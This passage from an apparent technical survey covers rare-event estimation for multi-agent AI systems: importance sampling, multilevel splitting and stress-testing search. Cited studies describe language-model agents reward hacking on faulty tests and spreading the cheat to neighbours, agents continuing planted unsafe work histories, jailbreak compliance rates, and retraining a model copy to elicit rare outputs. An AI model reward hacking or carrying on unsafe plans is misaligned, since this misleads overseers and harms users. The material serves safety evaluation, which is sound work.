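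Suppose an engineer knows which three agents are the relays and raises each one's probability of accepting the false notice from 0.01 to 0.5. Each relay that accepts contributes a factor of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 to the weight. The other 197 agents keep their old probabilities, so their factors are all 1. One run in eight now fails, and each failing run has a weight of 0.02³ = 0.000008, so the weighted failure rate is 0.000008/8, or one in a million.

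*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* splits the error of such an estimate into two parts. If r is the share of runs that fail under the proposal, and D is the variance of the failing runs' weights divided by the square of their mean, then

(relative error)² = [(1 − r)/r + D/r] / N.

A good proposal makes failures frequent and keeps their weights similar. Here one run in eight fails (r = 1/8) and all failing runs have the same weight (D = 0), so 700 runs give an error of 10%. Those runs take 2.8 million model calls, compared with 400 billion for direct sampling.

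### Finding a proposal

Engineers can sometimes design a proposal by hand. Blanchet, Li and Nakayama (2018), in *Rare-Event Simulation for Distribution Networks*, did so for networks in which a node that cannot meet its demand passes the excess to its neighbours, as regions of a power grid or web servers might. The network fails if the total excess is above a limit, which requires at least one node to be overloaded, meaning that its own demand exceeds its supply. Their proposal therefore picks a node, with probability proportional to its chance of overload, and draws demands in which that node is overloaded. This proposal can generate every failing run. The weight of a failing run is the sum of all the nodes' overload probabilities divided by the number of nodes overloaded in that run, so it never exceeds that sum.

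The same design would not help with the relay network. Forcing one randomly chosen agent to accept gains nothing because at least one of the 200 already accepts in 87% of ordinary runs. Raising every agent's error rate helps only a little. The best common rate, about 0.02, reduces the runs needed for an estimate with 10% error from 100 million to about 34 million.

The cross-entropy method, which falsifiers use to find a single failure, can also fit a proposal. For estimation, the refitting step has to include the weights:

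1. Draw a batch of runs, starting with the disturbance model as the proposal.
2. Keep the few percent with the best progress scores, or all the failing runs if there are more of those.
3. Weight each of these runs by p(x)/q(x).
4. Set each agent's new acceptance probability to the weighted share of these runs in which it accepted.
5. Repeat until failures are common. Then fix the proposal and draw a fresh batch for the estimate.

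Suppose the score counts the relays that accept. In a first batch of 10,000 runs, at least one relay accepts in about 300. Each relay accepts in about a third of those, so its new acceptance probability is about 0.34. In the second batch, nearly 4% of runs fail. All three relays accept in every failed run, so their probabilities rise to 1.

About ten of the 197 ordinary agents will, by chance, accept in none of the 300 runs from the first batch, so step 4 will set their acceptance probabilities to zero. The proposal can then no longer produce failures in which any of those ten accept, and the final estimate will be about 10% too low, however many runs the engineer adds. Averaging the new probabilities with the old ones prevents this.

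When a short list of probabilities cannot describe the proposal distribution, a trained model can define it instead, as in recent work on language models.

### Uneven weights and missed routes

The coin-toss search from the first section also makes one relay run in eight fail, but it is useless as a proposal. A run's weight is 99 times smaller for each ordinary agent that accepts instead of rejecting, and about half of them accept. With 700 runs, the estimate would almost always be below 10⁻⁹⁰. The true average depends on runs with very few acceptances, which coin tosses almost never produce. Reducing the error to 10% would take about 10⁶⁰ runs.

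The effective sample size detects this problem:

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w², summed over the failing runs.

The effective sample size n_eff equals the number of failing runs when all the weights are equal, and is close to 1 when one weight is far larger than the rest combined. In a batch of 700 runs, the proposal that changes only the relays produces about 88 failures and an n_eff of 88. Coin tosses produce just as many failures, but one or two of them account for almost all of the total weight.

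An estimate can be wrong even when its effective sample size is high. Suppose the network also fails whenever two other agents, a scheduler and its backup, both accept the notice. This happens in one run in 10,000, 100 times as often as the failure through the relays. An engineer who doesn't know about it raises only the relays' probabilities. In 93% of batches of 700 runs, the scheduler and its backup never both accept, so the engineer reports one failure in a million with an error of 10%, although the true rate is about 101 in a million.

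The estimate is still correct on average, because a few batches give values that are far too high. A run in which the scheduler and its backup accept but all three relays reject has a weight of 7.8, and a single such run pushes the estimate above 1%. But an engineer who draws one batch will almost always get an estimate that is too low.

The effective sample size cannot reveal the missed route because it is computed only from the weights of runs the engineer has drawn. In the 93% of batches without a failure through the scheduler, all the weights are equal and the effective sample size is at its maximum. *Iterative Unalignment* makes the same point about its own use of the formula. A fault shared by all three relays would be another missed route.

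We can check whether the proposal neglects some failures by calculating the weights it gives to failures found by other means, such as a falsifier or adaptive stress testing. The failure through the scheduler has a weight about a million times that of the failures through the relays, so this check would show that the proposal neglects it. The check can miss kinds of failure that aren't among those already known.

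### Cascading power outages

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Towards High-Efficiency Cascading Outage Simulation and Analysis in Power Systems*, applied importance sampling to a power grid, where components affect one another. Their simulator models a blackout in stages. At each stage it calculates every component's probability of failing from the current state of the grid, then multiplies these probabilities by a factor such as 1.5, up to a cap, so the engineer doesn't need to know in advance which components matter. The weight of a run is the product, over all stages, of the true probability of what happened divided by its altered probability.

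On a standard test grid with 300 connection points and a load of 24,000 MW, 2,000 runs of this method gave almost the same results as 50,000 runs of direct sampling for blackouts of up to 1,000 MW. Direct sampling found no larger blackouts, but the 2,000 runs included some of up to 1,400 MW, with an estimated probability of nearly 10⁻⁸. Doubling the failure probabilities instead produced blackouts of over 2,000 MW, with an estimated probability of around 10⁻¹⁶, but made the estimates for blackouts below 600 MW noisier than those from direct sampling.

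Guo and colleagues also tested a Chinese provincial grid with 1,122 connection points. For losses of at least 3,000 MW, their probability estimate had one-twentieth the variance of direct sampling with the same number of runs. For losses of at least 1,000 MW, the variance was about 40% higher than for direct sampling, although they describe it as lower.

Increasing every component's failure probability by the same factor works better here than in the relay network, because failures are so rare that the components that keep working barely affect the weight. The smallest estimated blackout probabilities are less reliable, however. Direct sampling could not confirm them, and with only 2,000 runs they probably depend on a few sampled paths. If the runs missed other paths to equally large blackouts, the true probabilities are higher.

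### Rare responses from language models

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* credits Wu and Hilton (2025) with formalising how to estimate the probability of rare outputs from language models. They applied importance sampling to the model's input. The 2026 methods below hold the prompt fixed and change how the model generates its response.

Dorman and colleagues tilt the distribution of responses towards high or low scores by multiplying each response's probability by exp(λ × score), where λ sets the strength and direction of the tilt. They can't sample from this distribution directly, so they cut an existing response at a random point and have the original model rewrite the rest. They always accept the new version if it has a higher λ × score, and otherwise accept it with probability exp(λ × change in score). They repeat this at many values of λ, then combine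 and reweight the samples to recover the original distribution.

Tilting was tested on TinyStories-8M, a story-writing model with 8 million parameters. One score measured how hard a story was to read. With about 400 million tokens for each approach, tilting measured probability densities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could. No single figure is given for the savings.

With strong tilts, the method often got stuck on repetitive text, including one story that repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times. Doubling the number of steps changed some estimates for extreme scores by almost as much as the estimates themselves. Tilting also needs a score with many possible values, so for a yes-or-no event the engineer has to find a substitute, such as a count of suspicious words.

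In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) built proposals by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to a model's internal activations as it generates text. The vector comes from the difference between the model's activations on safe and unsafe examples. They used the cross-entropy method to choose only three settings: the strength of the steering, when to switch back to the original model, and how much of the original model to mix in at each token.

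They tested five models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its most predictable answer to each. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74%. Importance sampling matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples and could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples. But at that probability, a benchmark of 10,000 direct samples contains only about one harmful answer, so agreement with it is weak evidence of accuracy. Harmless rewording of a request could also change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to real use.

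Steering requires examples of the behaviour, and these may be unavailable if the behaviour is very rare. *Iterative Unalignment* avoids the need for examples by retraining a copy of the model to serve as the proposal. In each of 300 rounds, the copy generates 128 responses and is then trained to make the event more likely, with a penalty for departing from the original model. The penalty increases if the effective sample size falls below a target. After training, the copy generates new responses for the estimate.

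The tests were simpler than undoing a model's safety training, which is what the name suggests. They used GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with about 120 million parameters, and Google's Gemma-2, with about 2.6 billion. Most of the 319 events were the appearance of a particular token, with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹. The table shows how many responses each method needed for 95% of its estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true value. The first row is an average over ten tokens, and the last column includes training.

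| Event in GPT-2 Small's response | Probability | Direct sampling | Iterative Unalignment | Total computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rare token, within 50 tokens | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,103 | About 950 times less |
| "the", "was", "connect" in that order, within 10 tokens | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times less |
| The same three words in any order | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times less |
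| "the", "was", "and" in that order, within 10 tokens | 0.0026 | 1,156 | 96 | 59 times more |

A factor of ten is a loose standard, which direct sampling meets with about 3/p runs for an event of probability p, enough for a 95% chance of seeing the event at least once. Even against this standard, the savings are large for very rare events. Training took more computation than it saved for six of the ten events that required three words, those with probabilities of about 8 in 100,000 or more.

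The estimates depend heavily on how the copy is trained. When the penalty was too small, the copy produced the event in only a few ways, and the estimates were far too low. Training the copy with the weighted cross-entropy method raised the frequency of three test tokens by a factor of less than nine, because the early batches contained almost no examples to learn from. The researchers also ran the tilting method of Dorman and colleagues on five tokens, with a somewhat larger computing budget than their own method used. It gave good or fair estimates for the two most common tokens but never produced the other three, whose probabilities were below two in a million. They did not tune it for each event, so a better setup might have improved its results.

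### When the random object is a conversation

These methods have worked on responses of up to a few hundred tokens from one model. A conversation among many agents is much longer, and the weight gains a factor for every token an agent writes under the proposal, but not for text an agent only reads.

Suppose a proposal changes each token's probabilities so slightly that the average squared weight grows by 0.01% per token. Over 50 tokens, it grows by only 0.5%. But a relay run with 4,000 calls of 100 tokens each contains 400,000 tokens, over which the average squared weight grows by a factor of about 10¹⁷, and the effective sample size shrinks accordingly. A proposal that works very well for single responses could therefore be useless for a whole population.

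The remedy is to change as little of the conversation as possible. If the engineer uses the altered model only for the three messages in which the relays decide, the other 3,997 calls each contribute a factor of 1, so the weights grow over 300 tokens instead of 400,000. But the engineer again has to know which agents matter and when. If the failure can happen through many agents in many orders, the proposal has to cover all those possibilities, and even three words in any order were harder than three words in a fixed order.

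An engineer could also work with decisions instead of tokens, so that a thousand wordings of "accepted" count as one event. The weights then have at most 200 factors in the relay example, but the engineer has to estimate each agent's probability of accepting, given the messages it has read. Errors in these estimates multiply, so if the estimated probability for each relay is 20% too high, the estimated failure probability will be 73% too high.

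If the simulator can read these probabilities directly, it can use fewer runs without needing a proposal. *Iterative Unalignment* checked its results this way, averaging the probability that the model gave to a rare word at each step instead of waiting for the word to appear. In the relay network, whenever the first two relays accept, the simulator could count the run as 0.01 of a failure without drawing the third relay's decision. This reduces the runs needed for a 10% error from 100 million to one million.

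Access to the models is another constraint, because steering and retraining require weights that companies often keep private. The basic version of tilting needs only the text, so it could work through a provider's interface. But after changing a message, it has to rerun everything that follows, which takes 2,000 calls on average in the relay example. Changing an early message also discards the later events that had brought the run close to failure, so the method would rarely accept such a change.

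Finally, each proposal is designed for one failure event. If the engineer later lowers the threshold from half of the agents to a third, the old proposal may miss new ways to fail. Liu and colleagues raise this problem for language models, and their method avoids it by drawing every token from the original model.

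## Multilevel splitting for rare cascades

Multilevel splitting also estimates how often a system fails, but it leaves the disturbance model unchanged. It saves computation by copying the runs that have already gone part of the way to failure. The method divides a rare event into stages, each fairly likely for a run that has reached the stage before it:

P(failure) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 | stage 1) × … × P(failure | last stage).

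The engineer estimates each factor from its own batch of runs and multiplies the results. Every token still comes from the original model, so long conversations don't build up the uneven weights that can make importance sampling unreliable.

### Copying runs at fixed stages

The fixed-effort version gives every stage the same number of runs, n:

1. Choose the stages, which are thresholds of the progress score.
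2. Start n runs from the beginning. When a run reaches the first threshold, stop it and save the simulator's full state.
3. Divide the number of runs that reached the threshold by n.
4. Draw n starting points from the saved states. Continue each one with fresh disturbances until it reaches the next threshold or ends.
5. Repeat until the last stage is the failure event, then multiply the shares.

In the relay example, the stage is the number of relays that have accepted the false notice. The relays decide in rounds 1, 2 and 3, so a run can no longer fail once any relay rejects, and the engineer can stop it there. With 10,000 runs per stage, about 100 pass the first stage. The engineer copies each of these about 100 times, and about 100 of the 10,000 copies pass the second stage. The third stage has about the same pass rate, so the estimate is about 0.01³, or one in a million.

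The squared relative errors of the stages add up. A stage that runs pass with probability p contributes (1 − p)/(np), which gives

relative error ≈ √(3 × 0.99 / (10,000 × 0.01)) ≈ 17%.

Splitting needs 30,000 partial runs, while direct sampling needs about 34 million runs for the same precision. Each partial run covers one round of 200 model calls, so splitting takes 6 million calls in total. Direct sampling could also stop runs at the first rejection, but it would still need about 6.8 billion calls.

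If an engineer counts acceptances without noticing that a rejection is final, about 300 runs pass the first stage. Two-thirds of them can no longer fail, so the error rises to 26%.

If we could place the stages freely and every partial run took the same compute, total compute would be lowest with about 20% of runs passing each stage. Estimating the probability of a one-in-a-million event with an error of 10% would then take about 30,000 partial runs, compared with about 90,000 for three stages that each pass 1% of runs. We can't place the stages freely in the relay network because a relay either accepts or rejects, with no state in between.

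With only 100 runs per stage, about 75% of estimates would be zero because at some stage no run would pass. The estimates would still be correct on average, but only because the nonzero ones average about four in a million.

*Short-Term Reliability Evaluation of Generating Systems Using Fixed-Effort Generalized Splitting* (Ansari, Mazhari and colleagues, 2020) describes two alternatives to fixed effort. Fixed splitting makes a set number of copies of every run that passes a stage. In the relay example, 100 copies keep the number of runs steady, but 1,000 copies would turn 10,000 runs into 100,000 at the second stage and a million at the third. Each failure then counts for less. In a coin-flipping example from Budde and colleagues, with seven copies after the first head and five more after the second, a success among the newest copies counts as 1/35. The other alternative keeps starting runs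 until a set number have passed, which rules out an estimate of zero but makes the amount of computation unpredictable.

### Letting the runs set the stages

When nobody knows where to put the thresholds, an adaptive version can choose them:

1. Simulate n runs to the end and record the highest score each one reaches.
2. Set the threshold so that a chosen share of the runs, such as the best 20%, lie above it.
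3. Discard the rest. Replace each discarded run with a copy of a survivor, restarted from the moment the survivor crossed the threshold.
4. Multiply the running estimate by the share that survived.
5. Repeat until the threshold would reach the failure event, then multiply by the share of runs that fail.

Adaptive multilevel splitting needs a finely graded score. In the relay network, 97% of runs tie at zero acceptances, so no threshold can separate the best 20%. Ansari and colleagues use an adaptive search only to choose the thresholds, then estimate the probability with a separate fixed-effort run.

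### Splitting in studies of power grids

Cascades suit splitting because they grow in steps, and the damage so far affects what happens next. A power grid simulator already counts failed lines, and that count can serve as the score. In *Splitting Method for Speedy Simulation of Cascading Blackouts*, Kim, Bucklew and Dobson (2013) restarted a blackout simulation from each stage to estimate the probability of blackouts of different sizes.

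*Towards Efficient Probabilistic Simulations of Cascading Outages in Power Systems* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) models blackouts that begin when one line fails. The simulator then keeps tripping the most overloaded line until no line is overloaded. Only the starting loads, wind and sunshine are random, so a copy restarted midway would repeat the original. The paper uses subset simulation, which varies these inputs instead. The method converts each input to a standard normal variable, multiplies it by 0.8 and adds 0.6 times a fresh random value. If the resulting cascade no longer reaches the current stage, the method goes back to the old inputs.

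On a test grid with 118 connection points, Li and colleagues estimated the probability that more than 14 lines fail. Subset simulation took 103 seconds and 100,000 direct runs took 956, so they report a speed-up of more than nine times. But the direct runs were also more accurate. The event has a probability of about 0.6%, so their relative error is about 4%, while subset simulation, with four stages of 2,000 runs, has a relative error of 8% at best. About 28,000 direct runs would match that accuracy, which reduces the speed-up to less than three times.

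Ansari and colleagues show that splitting's advantage over direct sampling depends on how rare the failure is. They estimated the probability that random breakdowns leave a small test grid with too little generating capacity, which is a simpler problem than a cascade. When that probability was about 0.5%, splitting took 23,000 evaluations and direct sampling took 21,500. When it was about 0.0035%, splitting took 34,000 and direct sampling took 3.25 million, 95 times as many.

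These results depend on good settings. Guo and colleagues, who used importance sampling to study blackouts, warn that splitting also needs careful tuning and that each stage may still take a huge number of simulation runs on a large grid.

### How splitting goes wrong

The most serious problem is a score that misses the real route to failure. An engineer who stops every relay run at the first relay's rejection will probably miss the failure through the scheduler and its backup, which occurs in one run in 10,000. Checking for this takes fairly little computation, because the first batch is an ordinary direct sample. Letting its 10,000 runs continue to the end uses 40 million calls and gives a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure through the scheduler.

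Very different situations can also get the same score. In *Rare-event sampling for stochastic dynamics in network systems using cluster updates*, Sun, Moody and Barthel (2026) simulated epidemics on the contact network of an Indian village. Most outbreaks died out before reaching five households, but a few reached well-connected people and spread to more than 20% of households. Two outbreaks of the same size get the same score even if only one has reached such a person. Splitting would then mostly copy outbreaks that are about to die out.

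Copies of the same run also share its early history. In the relay example, the roughly 100 failing runs at the end descend from only about 47 of the 100 that passed the first stage, and adding stages reduces the number of ancestors further. This does no harm if all the runs that pass a stage have the same chance of going on to fail, as they do here. If their chances differ, a few lucky ancestors can dominate the estimate, and the formula above will understate the error. A safer way to gauge the error is to repeat the whole procedure several times and measure how much the estimates vary.

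Sun and colleagues propose an alternative to copying trajectories. Their method starts from a trajectory with a large outbreak and repeatedly changes connected parts of it, across many people and moments at once, so that the result is always another large outbreak. They tested it on a network of 8,623 people, counting an outbreak as large if at least 1,200 were infected at the end. About one in a thousand direct simulations met that condition, while every trajectory from the new method did, and the average course of the epidemic was close to that in direct simulation. They did not compare the method with splitting on this network. The method also needs known infection and recovery rates, which agents that exchange free text do not have.

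Splitting doesn't help when a run jumps past several stages at once, as happens when the shared faulty update makes all three relays accept. Of 10,000 runs in the first stage, about 110 pass, and only about ten of those have the fault. Almost all later failures descend from those ten, so however many copies the engineer makes, the error is about 32%, the same as for direct sampling with 10,000 runs.

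Finally, the simulator has to save its state and restart from it. For a network of agents, the state includes every message history, file and pending tool call. Subset simulation doesn't need this, but it has to rerun the whole simulation after every change, which takes 4,000 calls in the relay example.

### Weighted ensembles of partial responses

Weighted ensemble sampling is a form of splitting that keeps some runs at every level of progress. Korngut, Vilk and Assaf (2024) used it in *Efficient weighted-ensemble network simulations of the SIS model of epidemics* to estimate how long a disease persists in large networks where some people have far more contacts than others. It worked in settings that earlier simulations could not reach, so splitting can work on at least some uneven networks. However, the rare event they studied was the disease dying out, not a large outbreak.

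Liu and colleagues brought the method to language models in October 2026. It works as follows:

1. Start N empty responses, each with a weight of 1/N.
2. Let the original model extend every response to the next checkpoint.
3. Group responses that seem to have similar prospects of ending in the rare event.
4. Give each group about the same number of places. Fill them by drawing from the group's responses in proportion to weight, and divide the group's total weight equally among the copies.
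5. Repeat until the responses are complete, then add up the weights of those that meet the definition of the event.

With 1,000 copies of the relay network, the first relay would have accepted in about ten after round 1, and those ten would have a total weight of 0.01. If the engineer groups the copies by that relay's decision, the ten grow to 500 with a weight of 0.00002 each, and the other 990 shrink to 500 with a weight of 0.00198 each.

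The estimate is correct on average however the responses are grouped. A response of weight w, in a group with total weight W and n places, gets nw/W copies on average. Each copy has a weight of W/n, so the expected total is still w. But the variance rises when a group mixes responses with different chances of reaching the event.

Liu and colleagues tested this on toxic stories from the language model TinyStories-33M. The first words of a story often give no sign of toxicity, so they first grouped responses by the model's internal activations and switched to a toxicity score at the eighth checkpoint. For a prompt with a toxic-story probability of about 1.2 in 100,000, the best grouping was 2.16 times as efficient as direct sampling. Another grouping based on activations was about as efficient as direct sampling, at 1.01 times. Poor groupings were less efficient, at 0.38 times for the toxicity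 score alone and 0.18 times for random groups.

Even with the best grouping, a single estimate from 14,336 responses had a standard deviation of about 1.6 times the true probability. The average of 40 estimates was within 4% of the reference value. The reference value has an error of about 28%, because it came from only about 13 toxic stories in a million, so the lower variance is better evidence for the method than the close match.

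They also tested jailbreaks on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For three categories of harmful request to Llama, with probabilities from 0.25% to 3.8%, the average of five splitting estimates was off by 14%, 16% and 26%. Two methods based on importance sampling were off by 31% to 129%. However, direct sampling with the same number of responses would have errors of about 9%, 7% and 28%. These results therefore do not show an advantage for splitting, probably because the events are too common for it to help.

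A clearer advantage is that the engineer can reuse the responses if the definition of failure changes. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold, making the event six to seven times as common, estimates from the same responses differed from the reference by 1% to 14%. The estimates from importance sampling were about 60% too low. Being able to reuse responses could matter more than a twofold gain in efficiency for a population of agents, where engineers often find out late which event they should have measured.

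Grouping by activations requires access to the model's internals. Without that access, an engineer could group by the failure score alone or use a separate model to compare the texts.

### Splitting on a model's activations

Text is hard to vary gradually, so *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (July 2026) applies adaptive splitting to activations, the numbers inside a model, which can be changed by small amounts. The rare event is that a random input makes one particular token the model's top prediction. The progress score is the model's score for that token minus the highest score of any other token. At each stage, the method discards the activations with the lowest progress scores, copies the others and shifts the copies slightly. It rejects any shift that takes the progress score below the current threshold, and favours shifts towards values that ordinary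 inputs produce.

This approach has a bias that ordinary splitting lacks, because it samples from a distribution fitted to the activations, and some of the extreme values it reaches may not correspond to any possible text. The tests used models with only one, two or four layers, and random token sequences as inputs.

The study also shows that the best method depends on how we measure error. Some common error measures become infinite when an estimate is zero, as estimates for rare events often are. The study's alternative stays finite, and the engineer can set how much more it penalizes underestimates than overestimates.

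When underestimates and overestimates were penalized about equally, splitting did better than its strongest rival, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. Quadratic Logit Decomposition recombines parts of observed activations and tends to overestimate the probability of rare events. It did better than splitting when an estimate ten times too low was penalized almost five times as heavily as one ten times too high. A safety auditor might reasonably prefer that penalty, while a team with limited time to investigate alarms might not. The engineer should choose the penalty before comparing methods and include estimates of zero in the comparison.

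### First fault, spread and recovery

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a collective failure as an epidemic. One agent starts doing something unsafe during ordinary work, other agents take over its plan, and some of those affected later correct themselves. This gives a natural set of stages for splitting in agent simulations. The first unsafe act could be stage 1, and later stages could require two, four and then eight affected agents. Recovery would not need its own stage, because it only makes a run less likely to reach the next one.

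Wu and colleagues tested how easily an agent continues an unsafe plan in 20 scenarios, such as releasing software or handling medical data. A Qwen model with weakened safeguards wrote an unsafe work history that ended just before a harmful action. The tested agent received this history as if it were its own earlier work, with the instruction "Continue". The four models in the main test caused harm in 0–5% of episodes on clean tasks and in 40–95% when continuing the unsafe history. When asked directly to do the same harmful task, they carried it out in 10–90% of episodes. Each scenario ran once per condition, so 5% is a single episode.

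Shortened histories had much less effect than full ones. DeepSeek's model did harm in 85% of episodes when it received the full history, but in none when it received about a quarter, half or three-quarters of it. One of the GLM models did harm in six of 60 episodes with a shortened history, and in all six the history still contained a complete tool call. A progress score for spread should therefore record whether an agent has received a complete action, not just how much unsafe text it has read.

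Multiplying the rate on clean tasks by the rate after exposure would not give the probability that a fault spreads. In splitting, each stage has to start from states that real runs reached in the stage before, but here a different model was set up to write the unsafe histories. Real first faults may be less complete or less persuasive, and other agents may never read them.

| Part of the process | What Wu and colleagues measured | What a population probability requires |
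|---|---|---|
| First fault | Harm in at most one of 20 clean tasks per model | The rate of first faults over a very large number of ordinary tasks |
| Contact | Whether supposedly separate test runs can exchange data | How often agents actually read one another's output |
| Spread | Harm after a supplied unsafe history | How often agents act on real faulty output and pass it on |
| Recovery | No recovery rate | How soon affected agents correct themselves or someone isolates them |

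The evidence on first faults is especially thin. Even for a model that did no harm in 20 clean tasks, the 95% upper limit on the first-fault rate is 13.9%. The chance of spread can differ between two deployments of the same model, because the tools that run them may allow different contact between containers. Wu and colleagues found that two containers started by mini-SWE-agent, a tool for running coding agents, could exchange data under its default settings, while another tool, Harbor, blocked the same route.

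They combine the later parts of the process in a reproduction number, R₀ = dq, where d is the average number of agents that receive an affected agent's work before that agent recovers or someone isolates it, and q is the probability that each recipient adopts the unsafe plan. If R₀ is below 1, a fault affects 1/(1 − R₀) agents on average, including the first. If R₀ is above 1, the fault can grow into a large cascade. This requires d to be above 2.5 if q is 0.4, but only above about 1.05 if q is 0.95. The formula treats contacts as independent, so it leaves out faults that strike many agents at once.

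Wu and colleagues stress that all of these quantities must come from the same deployment. Splitting could estimate them together by saving the full state of the network at each real first fault and continuing from there. Most of the computation would probably go into finding those faults. If one occurs in every 100,000 tasks, collecting 100 starting states by direct sampling takes ten million tasks.

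## Searching when many agents interact

Suppose that each of the 200 agents in the relay network suffers one of 10 possible disturbances in each of the 20 rounds. One run then contains 4,000 choices, so there are 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible disturbance sequences. With two agents, there would be 10⁴⁰, and each additional agent multiplies the number by 10²⁰.

The main difficulty is that one agent's error may be harmless unless several others have also gone wrong. If the agents didn't affect one another, an engineer could test them one at a time, and the size of the search space would matter less.

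### Failures that small tests miss

The three-aircraft tests of ACAS X in *Adaptive Stress Testing* exposed a fault that cannot appear in a two-aircraft test. The search found near mid-air collisions in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters and 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters. These rates are not comparable because the two-aircraft encounters started from different positions and the search ran twice as many passes on each.

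ACAS X aircraft coordinate in pairs, exchanging messages to settle which one climbs and which descends. When a third aircraft is present, one of the three may receive conflicting messages from the other two. It normally stays level while they climb or descend around it. In several of the failures, all three received conflicting messages at once. All three then received advisories to follow the same climb rate, so they kept closing in without gaining vertical separation. The ACAS X team already knew about this problem. More two-aircraft tests would not have exposed it, because an aircraft can only receive conflicting messages when there are two others to send them.

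Language-model agents can also change how other agents behave. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. Agents could report the fault or submit correct code anyway, but their instructions forbade code written only to pass the faulty test.

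Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. The rate was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted and 4% among those that saw only honest work. The wording of the instructions also mattered. When the instructions included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. In teams that had neither that sentence nor any earlier work to look at, 4 of 68 agents cheated.

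Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Three rounds after the cheat first appeared, 30% of agents were cheating when the honest ones stayed silent, and 12% when they posted warnings.

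Because Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, the results show more about how cheating spreads than about how often it starts. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Models differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

A disturbance model with a fixed 7% chance of cheating could not reproduce this spread, because an agent's chance of cheating depends on what it has just read. Since each agent in the networks saw only six others, a progress score could count the agents with a cheating neighbour as well as the cheaters.

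### Disturbing a few agents

The simplest way to shrink the search space is to disturb only a few agents. If the search may disturb three agents once each, it has to choose only the agents and a round and disturbance for each, which leaves about 10 trillion possibilities instead of 10⁴⁰⁰⁰.

If the limit is too low, the search cannot find the failure, as would happen with a limit of two in the relay network. Any such limit also excludes small changes that affect every agent, like the sentence in Vaid's instructions, unless the engineer adds the shared instructions to the list of possible disturbances.

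### Searching separately over who, when and what

Ten trillion possibilities are still too many to test. But if the engineer could settle the agents, rounds and disturbances one at a time, the possibilities would add up instead of multiplying, leaving 1,313,400 trios of agents, 8,000 combinations of rounds and 1,000 combinations of disturbances.

Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026), in *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, tried this on simulated swarms of 5 to 15 drones. Their search falsifies one drone's GPS position by 5 or 10 metres to try to make a different drone crash. It first builds a graph from a normal flight, showing how strongly each drone influences the others, and uses it to choose which drone to target. It then adjusts when the false signal starts and how long it lasts, to bring the other drone closer to an obstacle.

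With five drones and a 10-metre error, the search found a crash in 49% of missions, compared with 8% for random choices. Guiding only the choice of drones gave 12% and guiding only the timing gave 5%, so most of the improvement came from guiding both. The search also scaled fairly well. Going from five drones to 15 increases the number of ways to pair a target with a victim from 20 to 210, but the average number of runs only about doubled, from 7 to 13.

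The same tool found no failures in missions under a second control algorithm and would have classed them all as resilient, mainly because its graph picked the wrong drones. Yao and colleagues then built a successor without the graph. For each pair of drones, it compares a normal flight with one under the longest possible attack. If the victim passes the obstacle on opposite sides in the two flights, an attack of some length in between should make it crash. The successor found failures under both algorithms, in an average of 60.2% of missions for one and 86.5% for the other.

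Answering the questions separately works badly when the answers depend on one another. For example, the best message depends on the target, because a false delivery notice may work on a relay but have no effect on a scheduler.

Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, search much larger populations for the agents that would do the most damage if they turned hostile. Measuring the damage directly would mean training attackers for each possible choice of agents, and there are far too many choices. Instead, they use runs in which everyone cooperates to estimate how much an agent's reward would fall if it, or a given share of its teammates, turned hostile. They use these estimates to choose the agents, and only then train the attackers.

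The estimates correlated with the results of real attacks at 0.97 in a battle game and 0.91 in a taxi simulation. Li and colleagues' method did more damage than five other ways of choosing agents in 17 of 18 tests. In the battle game with 144 agents, 18 of them hostile, the team's reward was 505 when the method chose the hostile agents and 731 when they were chosen at random.

However, the estimate accounts for how many teammates are hostile but not which ones, so it cannot represent a failure that needs three particular agents, as in the relay network. Also, between 4% and 72% of the agents were hostile in the tests, while the relay failure needs only 1.5%.

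### Treating similar agents as interchangeable

Whether the relay network fails depends on which of its 200 agents accept the false notice, not just how many. A search that only counts acceptances would have 201 cases to check instead of 2²⁰⁰, but it would almost certainly miss the failure.

Agents that run on the same model can still differ because of where they are. In Li and colleagues' battle game, the agents that met the enemy most often did the most damage when they turned hostile. In Vaid's networks, an agent's behaviour depended on whether a neighbour cheated. It is therefore safer to group agents by role, permissions and neighbours as well as by model. In the relay network, this would put the relays in their own group, provided that their role is visible in the design.

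### Splitting a scene into small groups

*Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* tests a car turning left at a junction with four other cars nearby. It splits the scene into four pairs, each containing the tested car and one other. Each car has 900 possible states, so a pair has 810,000 and the whole scene, with all five cars, has about 6 × 10¹⁴.

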